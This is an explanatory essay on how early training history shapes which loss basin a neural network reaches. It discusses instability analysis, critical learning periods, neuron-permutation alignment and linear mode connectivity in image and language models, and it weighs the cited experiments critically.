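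Larger batches may make siblings agree sooner in ordinary training, because weaker noise should have that effect. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) includes experiments in which noise strength rose roughly in proportion to the learning rate and fell in proportion to the batch size. In a spawn-and-perturb experiment, though, both copies receive the same noise, so only the effect on sensitivity remains. Larger batches might reduce the noise without making the network less sensitive to it. For now, I'd treat the direction of both effects as unknown.

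### Why sensitivity might fade

The equation for δ gives a simple explanation of why warm-up helps. A smaller learning rate brings the multiplier 1 − ηh closer to 1. With h = −1, a hundred steps enlarge a difference about 14,000 times when η = 0.1, but only about 2.7 times when η = 0.01. Warm-up keeps the learning rate low while the network is most sensitive. The measured divergence wasn't exponential, so these numbers can illustrate the direction of the effect but not its size.

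Changes in curvature could have a similar effect without any change in the learning rate. In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (2025), language models were trained at a constant learning rate, and an estimate of their curvature fell roughly linearly with the training loss during much of early training, though not at the very beginning. If high curvature magnifies differences, later disturbances should grow less. This link is plausible, but the experiments didn't train siblings or measure barriers between them. Kwok and colleagues also speculate that Adam reduces stability through its effect on curvature.

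Another proposed cause is that training becomes nearly linear. For weights w close to some reference point w₀, we can approximate the network's output on an input x by

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

If this approximation held everywhere, the output would be a linear function of the weights. The usual classification loss is a convex function of the output, so it would also be convex in the weights. A convex function never rises above the straight line joining two points on its graph, so there could be no barriers.

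In suitably initialised, very wide networks with small learning rates, the linear approximation holds well from the start of training. The gradients at initialisation then determine a fixed measure of similarity between examples, called the neural tangent kernel, which governs how the network learns. Fort and colleagues tracked this kernel in ordinary networks, where it changes during training. Kwok and colleagues interpret those results as showing that a linear kernel can approximate training after an initial chaotic phase. On this account, a network commits as it enters the nearly linear phase, and wide networks commit sooner because they start closer to it.

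This would explain a lot, including the success of the wide ResNet-8. But siblings of ResNet-20 finish far apart even when there is no barrier between them, so the approximation would have to hold over a long stretch of weight space, not just near the checkpoint. The loss can also look convex between successive updates well before siblings become connected. Near-linear dynamics and commitment seem to begin at around the same time in these networks, but experiments that changed one while holding the other fixed would be much better evidence that one causes the other.

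### Starting from a pre-trained network

Fine-tuning starts from weights that have already been trained for a long time, so we might expect the network to be committed to a basin from the first step. Image classifiers mostly behave this way. Neyshabur and colleagues found no loss barrier between networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, and the spawn-and-perturb results show how much perturbation such networks can tolerate.

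Kwok and colleagues pre-trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, disturbances of up to 1 per cent of the initial scale produced barriers of 0.00 to two decimal places, even when applied at about the first step. The barriers never exceeded 0.01 when the network was pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. A network that had completed only 0.24 per cent of its pre-training behaved much more like one trained from scratch.

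For the final stretch of CIFAR-100 pre-training, a disturbance of σ = 0.00001 left the copies 39.4 units apart in weight space at the end of fine-tuning, and one a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. A tiny early difference still had a large effect on where each copy finished, but it didn't put a barrier between them.

In language models, more pre-training sometimes led to larger barriers. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of MultiBERT, a family of text models, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 steps of pre-training, and fine-tuned them on five language tasks. Earlier disturbances during fine-tuning always led to larger barriers, as in image models. The barriers were largest for the 2,000,000-step checkpoint on QNLI (judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and RTE (judging whether one text follows from another).

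They suggest that the model had become too closely fitted to its pre-training data, and point out that the last checkpoint was less accurate on these two tasks before fine-tuning. This is weak support, because all three checkpoints scored between 44 and 54 per cent on questions with two possible answers, which is close to chance. The last checkpoint was easier to knock into another basin, but after fine-tuning it was also the most accurate on both tasks, with 91 per cent on QNLI against 89 and 84 for the earlier ones.

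The pattern also appears in models other than MultiBERT. OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, had higher barriers after fine-tuning on mathematics problems when it started from later pre-training checkpoints. Kwok and colleagues compared checkpoints at 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also compared two vision transformers of the same size, which process images with an architecture borrowed from language models. The one with an extra round of training on ImageNet before fine-tuning had barriers about ten times as large as the other's. So whether a model shows the pattern probably doesn't depend on whether it processes images or text. But each of these fine-tuning results is an average of only two runs, and the models differ in too many ways to isolate a cause.

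Fine-tuning uses a different loss, so a network deep inside a basin of its pre-training loss could be close to a ridge of the fine-tuning loss. Commitment during pre-training therefore doesn't guarantee commitment during fine-tuning, and the history that explains the final basin may have to include events from both stages.

### Language models during pre-training

No published experiment appears to have copied a language model at successive points in pre-training, trained the copies separately, and measured the loss barriers between them. We therefore don't have a commitment time for language-model pre-training comparable to the ones for image classifiers.

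The closest work is a branching experiment by Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. They trained small models that predict text one byte at a time, copied them at four points in training, and gave each copy the remaining data in a different order. They measured how much two models disagree, rather than the barrier between them, by how much the loss falls when their predictions are pooled. They compared this with the disagreement between two models trained separately from different random weights.

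For five sizes of model, from about 2.7 million to 170 million weights, the copies retained the following share of that disagreement:

| Share of training before copying | Disagreement retained |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–95% |
| 2.5% | 83–89% |
| 12.5% | 66–70% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% |

The share lost grew roughly as the square root of the fraction of training that the models had in common. No sudden drop marked a point of commitment. That doesn't rule one out, because in the 2020 image experiments the number of disagreements between siblings also didn't show the step at which barriers vanished. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had only one original run at each size, so we can't tell how much the timing varies between runs.

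*Subspace Chronicles* (2023) compared whole training runs of MultiBERT language models. Models with the same initial weights but slightly different data were more similar internally than models with the same data but different initial weights. The effect of the initial weights lasted through the 20,000 steps examined, even though small disturbances at the start of training can change which basin an image classifier ends up in.

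*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of separately trained models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and smaller ones never reconverged. Timing measured in a small language model may therefore be a poor guide to the timing in a large one.

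## Critical learning periods and what they show about early history

Most of the disturbances so far were small and had nothing to do with the task, such as a reshuffled dataset or a nudge to the weights. Researchers studying critical learning periods use a much larger disturbance. They train a network on defective data early on, then on good data for a long time, and check whether it catches up. If it doesn't, the early phase was a critical learning period.

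### Blurred images

The term comes from biology. A cataract in infancy can leave a child with poor sight in the affected eye even after surgery, and the damage is worse if the cataract appears early or lasts long. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, imitated this with a convolutional network and the CIFAR-10 photographs, which are 32 pixels square. For the first t₀ epochs they shrank each image to 8 by 8 pixels and enlarged it again, which destroys fine detail but leaves rough shapes and colours. They then trained on the sharp images for another 160 epochs regardless of t₀, so every network had as much training on sharp images as a network that never saw blurred images.

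If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up. In the worst cases it made about three times as many errors as a normal network.

In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none when it began much later. Starting the blur at the first epoch did less harm than starting it around epoch 30, so an earlier disturbance doesn't always do more harm.

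These times are late compared with commitment under SGD noise, which ResNet-20 reached within about five epochs on the same images. The networks and training settings differ, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable. But if this network commits on a similar schedule, blur can still damage it long after reshuffling the data has stopped changing its basin. We should expect this if commitment depends on the size of the disturbance, since 40 epochs is more than 15,000 training steps on blurred images.

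Achille and colleagues also found critical periods in a ResNet-18, in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and when training with Adam instead of SGD. The impairment was greater in deeper networks.

### Which defects leave lasting harm

Some drastic changes to the data did no lasting harm. When Achille and colleagues turned the images upside down early in training, or scrambled which label went with which class, the network recovered soon after they corrected the defect. Replacing the images with random noise did some lasting harm, but less than blurring them did.

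The comparison between noise and blur is surprising because a blurred photograph contains far more information about its subject than noise does. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blur that photographs have no fine detail. The filters in the network's first layer fit this account. In a normal network, many of them respond to fine patterns, but in a network trained on blurred images for a long early period, they were smooth and stayed smooth after training switched to sharp images. An upside-down photograph keeps all its edges and textures, so the lower layers can learn what they need from it.

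*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (Pawlak, 2025), a short single-author preprint, reproduced the blur result in a ResNet-18 and tested many other defects. At moderate strength, changes in brightness or colour saturation left no measurable gap in accuracy. Fog, snow and motion blur reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, while coarse pixels, heavy JPEG compression and frosted-glass distortion reduced it more. Pawlak also trained networks on just 1,000 undamaged images, 2 per cent of the dataset, before giving them the rest. This warm start left a larger gap than the damaged images did.

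### When regularisation matters

Weight decay and data augmentation are forms of regularisation, which helps a network do well on new data as well as its training data. One can treat their absence as a defect. In *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) switched them on and off at different times during 200 epochs of training.

Switching either one off after about epoch 100 did no measurable harm, but switching weight decay on late did. A ResNet-18 that had weight decay throughout finished with about 5 per cent test error on CIFAR-10, and one that had it only from epoch 50 finished with about 7 per cent. From epoch 50 onwards the two networks were minimising the same loss function on the same data, so the shape of the final landscape can't explain the difference. Any explanation has to include what happened in the first 50 epochs, so a pure equilibrium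 explanation of test error fails here.

Weight decay for a single stretch of 50 epochs raised accuracy by 1.92 points if it began at the start of training, 1.39 if it began at epoch 25, and 0.24 if it began at epoch 50. Data augmentation had no such sharp window, and in these networks it helped about equally whenever it came. (If a costly measure helps only early, one can save computation by dropping it afterwards. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes a way to find the epoch at which to do so.)

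When Golatkar and colleagues switched weight decay off late in training, test accuracy stayed the same but the overall size of the weights changed considerably, which showed that the network was not stuck. They also projected whole training trajectories onto the two directions in which the weights varied most. Runs that lost weight decay at epoch 25 or 50 ended in different areas of this projection, while runs that lost it between epochs 75 and 200 ended at different points in one shared area.

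They conclude that early regularisation steers training towards a region with many equally good solutions, and that it doesn't matter which of these the network reaches. The evidence that this is a choice of basin followed by convergence is weaker than the close resemblance suggests. Neither a two-dimensional picture of millions of weights nor the distance between two endpoints can show whether the loss rises between those endpoints. "Equally good" refers to test accuracy, which two networks can share while disagreeing about many individual images.

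### Restarting the learning rate

The harm from blur may be less permanent than it first appeared. In Pawlak's replication, the learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls by 3 per cent each epoch. If it keeps falling during the blur, a network trained on blurred images for 140 epochs starts training on sharp ones at a learning rate of about 0.0014, compared with 0.1 for a normal network. It therefore has less chance to learn from sharp images, even if it trains on them for as long as the normal network does.

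When Pawlak reset the learning rate to 0.1 at the end of the defective phase, the warm-start gap disappeared and most of the blur gap closed. Networks recovered more at higher restart rates, while restarting below the scheduled rate widened the gap.

To test whether the falling learning rate caused the critical period, Achille and colleagues also trained with a constant rate. They still found a critical period, though a longer one. The constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their other runs. The result rules out the decline in the learning rate as the sole cause, but small steps remain a possible explanation because both designs impose them during the attempted recovery.

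Some of the blur gap survived the restart, so small steps don't fully explain it either. The result comes from one architecture and one dataset, in a preprint of a few pages. Still, it is a good reason to read "permanent" in this literature as "permanent under the training schedule used".

Recovering accuracy doesn't show that a network has moved to a different region of the loss landscape. Pawlak suggests that a low learning rate may trap a network in a narrow region and that a higher one lets it out, but measured no barriers. The restart might instead let the network improve within the region it was already in. In the 2020 experiments, stable siblings remained connected after a restart, but that control compared the two copies only with each other, so it doesn't rule out that both moved.

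### Fisher information

To find out what changes inside the network, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly its predictions depend on its weights. Let p_w(y|x) be the probability that a network with weights w assigns to label y for image x. If we change the weights by a small amount δw, the predictions shift by an amount roughly proportional to

δw · F δw

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Because F has a row and a column for every weight, it is far too large to compute in full. Its trace, the sum of the entries on its diagonal, is manageable:

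tr(F) = E_x E_y ‖∇_w log p_w(y|x)‖²

To estimate this, we take an image x, sample a label y from the network's own predictions, and compute the gradient of that label's log-probability with respect to the weights. The trace is the average squared length of this gradient. A high value means small changes to the weights would alter the predictions a lot. F also approximates the Hessian of the loss, so its trace is a rough measure of curvature.

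The trace rose steeply at first and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving slowly. When plotted against the epoch at which the blur began, the harm from a 40-epoch blur followed much the same curve. This agreement is suggestive, but Achille and colleagues fitted one curve to the other with three adjustable constants, and two single-humped curves aren't hard to match that way.

In a normally trained network, most of the Fisher information was in the middle layers. In a network trained on blurred images until epoch 100, most of it was in the upper layers and stayed there after the blur ended. When the blur ended sooner, the network partly reorganised and the upper layers' share fell.

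### A bad basin or a bottleneck

The harm grows smoothly with the length of the blur. For this reason, Achille and colleagues reject the explanation that blur sends the network into a bad basin (in their terms, a bad attractor) from which later training can't free it. A network close to a bad attractor should either fall into it and do badly or escape and do well, so the error should jump at some value of t₀.

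This is a good argument against a single bad basin that catches every run at the same moment, but it is weaker against other versions. Suppose that a normal run ends with 8 per cent error and a trapped one with 24 per cent. If a longer blur traps a larger share of runs, the *average* error rises smoothly from 8 to 24 even though no single run ends in between. To exclude this, we'd need to check whether the errors of many separate runs with the same length of blur form two clusters. There could also be many basins of varying quality, with a longer blur leading to a worse one. The partial reorganisation of the layers does support Achille and colleagues, since it suggests that the damage comes in degrees within a single network.

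They propose instead that a network passes through narrow bottlenecks of high curvature as it learns useful features, and then enters a wide valley. The rise and fall of the Fisher trace marks this passage. The network can still change course if the data change before it gets through the bottlenecks, but after that it is trapped in whatever valley it has reached.

A single bottleneck would also produce a jump, because a run has either passed it or not. Achille and colleagues seem to assume several bottlenecks, since they write of the network crossing all of them. Either several bottlenecks or several basins would smooth the curve, so the smoothness of the harm doesn't favour one account over the other.

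The curvature evidence is also mixed. Blurred networks had a higher Fisher trace than normal ones and did worse. But among the networks that Golatkar and colleagues trained with different timings of weight decay, those with a higher peak trace did better, with a correlation of 0.92 between peak trace and test accuracy. For the trace at the end of training, the correlation was 0.29, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that curvature can be either too low or too high. That may be right, but it lets the account fit a result in either direction. The 0.92 correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because early weight decay raised both the peak and the accuracy, possibly as separate effects.

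Recovery after a learning-rate restart is hard to reconcile with either account if "trapped" means that the network can never escape, but it is compatible with both if the network is trapped only at small step sizes. Since nobody has measured the loss between a damaged network and a normal one, the basin account remains open, and the bottleneck account is a reasonable hypothesis with indirect support.

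### Critical periods without SGD noise

One possible mechanism is easier to see in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in succession with nothing nonlinear in between. These networks can compute only linear functions, but their training equations are nonlinear, and we can solve them in simple cases. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) studied two such cases in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*.

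The first has two pathways, a and b, whose outputs add up, somewhat like two eyes. An earlier study, *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), had blurred the images entering one of two pathways in an ordinary network. Kleinman and colleagues instead stopped pathway b from learning for a while. Suppose that some feature of the task has strength s, and that the pathways currently contribute k_a and k_b towards it. If each pathway has D layers and starts from small, evenly balanced weights, their equations reduce to

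dk_a/dt ∝ k_a^(2 − 2/D) · (s − k_a − k_b)

with the same form for b. The second factor is the part of the feature that the network has yet to learn. The first factor gives an advantage to whichever pathway is ahead, and the advantage grows with depth.

For example, let s = 10, and suppose that blocking b early has left k_a at 0.1 and k_b at 0.01. With two layers, the pathways keep their ratio of ten to one and finish at about 9.1 and 0.9. With four layers, they finish at about 9.98 and 0.02. If we block b only after k_a + k_b has reached 10, the block changes nothing because the second factor is already zero.

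Simulations of a four-layer network were consistent with this. With a block during the first 150 epochs, pathway a learned every feature. A block that began at epoch 400 affected only the features that the network hadn't yet learned, and one that began at epoch 750 had almost no effect. Early history determined how the pathways divided the features, but nobody could have detected this from the outputs, because the network as a whole learned the same function every time.

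In the second case, early training does affect the outputs. The task is to fill in a 100-by-100 table of numbers when only some of the entries are known. The table has a low rank, meaning that a few underlying patterns generate it. Kleinman and colleagues trained a three-layer network on a table of rank 10 and then switched to one of rank 5. When 2,000 entries were known, a long first stage permanently worsened the network's guesses for the unknown entries. Starting with a table of rank 2 instead did no harm. A single-layer network showed no critical period, but it couldn't guess the unknown entries in any case.

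With 3,000 or 4,000 known entries, the harm disappeared. At 4,000, the network ended with exactly five patterns however long the first stage had been, so this outcome has an equilibrium explanation, at least over the range of starting points tested. With 2,000 entries, many different tables fit the known numbers, and which one the network reaches depends on where it was when the task changed. Whether the network's final state needs a historical explanation therefore depends on how tightly the data constrain the answer.

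These simulations computed every gradient from all the available data, so they contained no SGD noise at all. Critical periods can occur without it.

### Speech models

Two recent studies looked for similar effects in models of speech, and their results don't match the blur experiments very closely.

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognisers on one language and then switched abruptly to another, as happens to children adopted abroad. They kept the learning rate from falling late in training, because small steps could have artificially preserved the early learning. A model trained on German and then French soon lost its German and finished with 93.6 per cent accuracy in French. A model trained only on French for the same total number of steps reached 93.7 per cent. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues describe their findings as critical-period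 effects, but the early German did not cause a critical-period defect as defined here.

Early training on German left traces in the network that didn't show in its final accuracy. The model's four lowest layers still organised German speech somewhat as a German model does. When the training language changed back to German, the model reached 70 per cent accuracy in 14.3 per cent fewer steps than the French-only model. A model trained on English before French had almost no such advantage, so earlier training on just any second language doesn't explain it. Swapping the lowest layers with those of a French-only model removed much of the advantage.

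Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, found no clear critical period. They trained the speech model HuBERT on recordings of adults talking to small children, first in one language and then in another, and tested whether it could tell similar speech sounds apart. Longer training in the first language generally left the model better at the second, or no worse. Every model with a first language did worse in the second than models trained only on the second, but the gap was largest after a short first stage, the reverse of the blur result.

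Their training method complicates the comparison. HuBERT learns from labels that an earlier version of itself produces, so a longer first stage may have improved the labels for the second. The two-language models also went through an extra round of training, which might account for some of the shortfall. It seems safe to conclude from both studies that early training on different data doesn't always lower final performance. The harm from blur depends on what a network learns from blurred photographs, and a network may learn much from one human language that is useful for the next.

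### Systematic and contingent causes

Blur and SGD noise are both part of a network's early history, but blur is systematic while SGD noise is contingent. Blur pushes every run in roughly the same way, so we can predict before training starts that a network with 100 epochs of blur will do worse than one without. SGD noise differs from run to run, and we can't predict from the training recipe which way it will push a particular network.

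In the example of the ball and two wells, the random kick was a contingent cause. Suppose instead that we tilt the whole landscape for the first unit of time, so that the motion becomes

dx/dt = x − x³ − 0.2

The tilt makes balls released at 0.05 and 0.1 cross to the left and settle at −1 instead of +1. To explain this, we need the tilt, which is a historical fact, but not the individual history of either ball. If the tilt comes when a ball is already near +1, the ball shifts slightly to the left and returns when the tilt ends.

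Critical-period experiments show that a cause acting early in training can have a larger lasting effect than the same cause acting late. This is strong evidence against explaining final accuracy solely by the landscape at the end of training. It isn't evidence that random differences between runs determine which basin a network ends up in, because a temporary systematic cause can produce a critical period without chance. Evidence for the role of random differences has to come from experiments like instability analysis.

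An early blur explains why *all* the networks in one group do worse than those in another, while SGD noise might explain why two networks in the same group ended in different places. In unpruned ResNet-20s, SGD noise seems to have had very little effect on accuracy, whereas blur can triple the error. So we can't use the size of the blur effect to argue that contingent history is important.

### The missing barrier test

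A systematic cause might still act by determining which basin the network ends up in, as the tilt does. To find out, we would have to measure the barrier between a network with an early defect and a normal one. No published study appears to have done this for blur or warm starts.

The nearest result comes from *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022). They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, whose position indicated the correct label, and trained a ResNet-18 on these images. The network came to rely on the box, and its performance fell sharply when they moved the box at random. They found no straight path of low loss between this network and one trained without boxes, even after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other (which changes the weights but not the function), though they easily found curved paths. Different training data can therefore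 leave networks in different loss basins, at least when the difference lasts throughout training. This may not apply to an early blur, which is temporary and is followed by a long period in which both networks train on the same images.

To test whether early blur moves a network into a different loss basin, we could copy a checkpoint that is already stable to SGD noise and train one copy on blurred images for 40 epochs and the other on sharp images for 40 epochs. We would then train both on sharp images with identical noise and check for a barrier between them. Finding a barrier between two separately trained networks, one with early blur and one without, would tell us little, because Neyshabur and colleagues also found barriers between two normal networks.

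The two ends of the line may have different error rates, so we'd also need a measure that doesn't count a steady climb from one to the other as a hump. Lubana and colleagues' definition does this by comparing each point on the line with a weighted average of the two ends. A consistent hump across runs would mean that blur moves even a committed network to another basin. If there were no hump but the blurred copy were still less accurate, the damage would lie inside the basin, and knowing which basin the network is in wouldn't be enough to explain its accuracy.

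## Whether different basins hold different functions

Early noise might determine which basin a network ends up in without affecting what it learns. If we swap two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, the weights change but the network computes the same function. If basins differ only by such swaps, early history explains which of many equivalent basins a run reached, but not which function it learned. Similarly, in the example of the ball and two wells, early history explained the sign of x but not its size.

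### Reordering neurons

Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output:

f(x) = v₁ r(w₁x) + v₂ r(w₂x)

Here r(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. In network A, w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and both v's are 1. Its first neuron responds to positive inputs and its second to negative ones, so f(x) = |x|. Network B has the same v's but w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, so it also computes |x|, with its neurons in the opposite order.

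Suppose the task is to output |x| at x = 1 and x = −1, and the loss is the squared error. A and B both have a loss of 0. If we average their weights, w₁ and w₂ both become 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input and has a loss of 1. By the straight-line test, A and B are therefore in different basins. If we swap B's neurons before averaging, its weights are identical to A's and the barrier disappears.

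This works in any layer. Let W be the matrix of weights coming into the layer, b its biases, U the matrix of weights going out, and P a matrix that reorders the neurons. The replacements

W → PW, b → Pb, U → UPᵀ

leave the function unchanged because Pᵀ undoes the reordering before the next layer uses the result. This is permutation symmetry. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! possible orders, and a ResNet-50 has about 10^55,109 equivalent arrangements of its weights.

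### The case for a single basin

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that the neurons in most networks trained with SGD could be reordered so that no barrier remained between any two of the networks. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tested this in *Git Re-Basin* by training pairs of networks from different random weights and then aligning them, which means reordering one network's neurons to match the other's.

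They couldn't try every order of the neurons, so they used three approximate methods. Activation matching runs the training data through both networks and pairs the neurons that respond most similarly. Weight matching uses only the weights, and searches for the order that brings the two sets closest together. It adjusts one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, until no adjustment brings them closer, which usually takes seconds or a few minutes. The third method searches for the order that gives the lowest loss halfway along the line between the networks. It produced the lowest barriers but needed far more computation.

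Ainsworth and colleagues found no barrier between separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 after aligning them, and they believe this was the first such result. On ImageNet, alignment lowered the barrier without removing it. They also constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering can connect without a barrier, though SGD would be unlikely to find them. Whether a barrier remains therefore depends on how we train the networks as well as on their architecture.

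Whether alignment merges basins depends heavily on network width. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) point out in *BUMP* that the 2022 result required networks 16 to 32 times wider than the standard version, with a particular kind of normalisation. Jordan and colleagues later removed the restriction on normalisation, but when Kiss and colleagues aligned ResNet-20s of standard or double width, large barriers remained. Much of the evidence that early noise determines which basin a network ends up in comes from networks of roughly this size, while the evidence that alignment merges the basins comes from much wider networks. Wide networks also tend to be more stable before any alignment, so we can't assume that the two results apply to the same networks.

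### Alignment in transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have more symmetries than the order of their neurons. An attention head, the part of a transformer that decides which words to use when processing another, compares words using the product W_Q W_Kᵀ of two weight matrices. For any invertible matrix M, we can replace W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K M⁻ᵀ, and M cancels:

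(W_Q M)(W_K M⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

A search over neuron orders alone would miss these equivalent networks. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) therefore used a larger family of transformations that don't change what either network computes. These include changes like M, reorderings of the attention heads, and rotations of the internal vectors that pass from layer to layer. Li and Shen used weight matching to choose the reorderings, then adjusted the continuous transformations of both networks to lower the loss along the line between them.

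After this procedure, language models with 160 million weights had almost no barrier on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, but small barriers remained in models with billions of weights. A large image transformer stayed above 69 per cent accuracy on ImageNet along the whole line. These results extend the case for a single basin well beyond small image classifiers and suggest that some barriers remained in earlier work because researchers used too few symmetries or too weak a search.

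Architecture also determines which symmetries exist. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) studied rotary positional encoding, a common way of giving a transformer information about word order. It inserts a rotation R between the query and key matrices, so the product becomes W_Q M R M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ. M now cancels only if MR = RM for every rotation the encoding uses. In a head with 64 channels, this reduces the number of free values in M from 4,096 to 64. Two weight settings that compute the same function in one transformer may therefore compute different functions in another. Tran and colleagues also found that the positional encoding affected whether networks were linearly connected after alignment and how much that connectivity varied.

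### What alignment leaves unchanged

Suppose A and B give different answers for 300 test images. Reordering B's neurons changes none of its answers, so after alignment their answers still differ on the same 300 images. Two networks can therefore compute different functions even when the barrier between them is zero after alignment. The zero barrier shows only that a reordered copy of B, which computes exactly the same function as B, has no barrier between it and A.

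If every function that training can produce had a copy in every basin, that would matter for a two-stage explanation, because knowing the basin wouldn't narrow down the function at all. Trained networks would still differ, but we'd need something other than the choice of basin to explain the differences.

Kiss and colleagues found signs that aligned networks have learned partly different things. They took pairs of ResNet-20s sixteen times the standard width and moved each network's weights a tenth of the way towards its aligned partner's. Test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards an unaligned partner lowered it by 0.07 points, and moving in a random direction made almost no difference. If the partner were a copy with its neurons reordered, perfect alignment would have made the weights identical, and the move would have changed nothing. The gain is small and its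 cause is unclear, so we can't infer from it how different the two functions are.

### Text classifiers with different strategies

The clearest evidence that different basins can hold different functions comes from language. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja and colleagues compared many copies of BERT, a pre-trained text model, fine-tuned on the same task with different randomness. They used three tasks:

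- MNLI: judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 networks.
- QQP: judging whether two questions posted on the website Quora mean the same thing, with 100 networks.
- CoLA: judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, with 48 networks.

Within each task, the networks started from the same pre-trained weights. On CoLA they differed only in the order of the data. On MNLI and QQP they also differed in the random starting weights of a final layer added for the task, so SGD noise wasn't the only source of variation.

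Juneja and colleagues measured the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair of networks, using ordinary examples from the task. They call this the convexity gap. It can reveal a bump in the loss that the usual barrier misses because the loss slopes elsewhere along the line. They then grouped the networks so that the gaps within each group were small. The networks formed two clusters on MNLI and two on QQP, while on CoLA one network was separate from the other 47.

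They also tested the networks on diagnostic examples, which are designed to expose shortcuts. "The nurse thanked the pilot" doesn't imply "The pilot thanked the nurse", but a network that relies only on shared words will probably classify it as implied. The table compares the clusters' average scores on ordinary and diagnostic examples. The QQP scores are F1 scores, which combine two kinds of error and reach 1 for a perfect classifier. The CoLA scores are correlations between the network's outputs and the correct answers.

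| Task and examples | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 84.4% correct | 83.9% correct |
| MNLI, misleading shared words | 30.1% correct | 9.6% correct |
| QQP, ordinary | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP, rearranged words | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA, ordinary | 0.601 | 0.600 (one network) |
| CoLA, sentences from new sources | 0.537 | 0.576 (one network) |

On MNLI, the clusters' scores differed by half a percentage point on ordinary examples and by a factor of three on the misleading ones. All 12 networks in the smaller cluster scored well below the larger cluster's average on the misleading examples. Neither cluster did well compared with the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. Scores varied widely within the larger cluster, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so the basin only partly determined how a network handled these examples.

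The smaller cluster tended to do better on another kind of trap, in which the second sentence is a complete phrase from the first, so its networks aren't simply worse. For example, "If the baby cried, the dog barked" doesn't imply "the baby cried". Juneja and colleagues take this to mean that the larger cluster uses sentence structure, sometimes wrongly, while the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words. This can't fully explain the result, because every word of "the baby cried" also appears in the longer sentence, so a network that only checked for shared words should fail here too. The reversal is still good evidence that the clusters behave differently, even if we don't know exactly what each one is doing.

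The other two tasks give weaker support. On QQP, the difference on rearranged sentences is small, and ordinary examples separate the clusters more clearly relative to the variation within them. One QQP basin may just contain slightly better classifiers. On CoLA, a single unusual network isn't enough to support a general claim about basins.

The clusters also don't exactly match loss basins as defined here. When Juneja and colleagues used the ordinary barrier instead of the convexity gap on MNLI, the clusters were less distinct and predicted performance on misleading examples less well. The distance between the networks' weights predicted that performance well, and they acknowledge that distance might be the more important property. The barriers show that the networks are separated, but not that the barriers cause the difference in behaviour.

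Reordering neurons doesn't seem to explain the separation. Juneja and colleagues tried to align neurons within the attention heads using the methods from *Git Re-Basin*, and the best order was the one the networks already had. This isn't very surprising, since all the networks started from the same pre-trained weights and their neurons were already in matching positions. Juneja and colleagues didn't try the larger family of transformations that Li and Shen later used, so some other symmetry might connect the clusters. Even if one did, the networks would still give different answers to the misleading examples.

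### Slow runs or separate destinations?

The finished MNLI networks could have formed two clusters without committing to different basins. All runs might have been on a path through the worse cluster to the better one, with the slower runs still in the worse cluster when training ended. Naomi Saphra, one of the researchers on the project, describes this worry in her essay *Interpretability Creationism*. She argues that a researcher who looks only at finished networks can easily mistake a passing stage for a lasting difference.

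To check, the team compared QQP networks at several stages of fine-tuning. Those near the boundary between the clusters sometimes drifted towards the better one, while those near the middle of either cluster became more firmly part of it during training. This is evidence that the central networks of the two clusters were heading to different places, and it shows that some of the others had not yet committed to a cluster. However, the fine-tuning lasted three epochs, and much longer training might still have moved some of the central networks.

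The team did this check on QQP, while the large behavioural difference was on MNLI. We therefore have good evidence of a difference in strategy on MNLI and of lasting separation on QQP. It's reasonable to think that both apply to MNLI, but following the MNLI runs over time would test this more directly.

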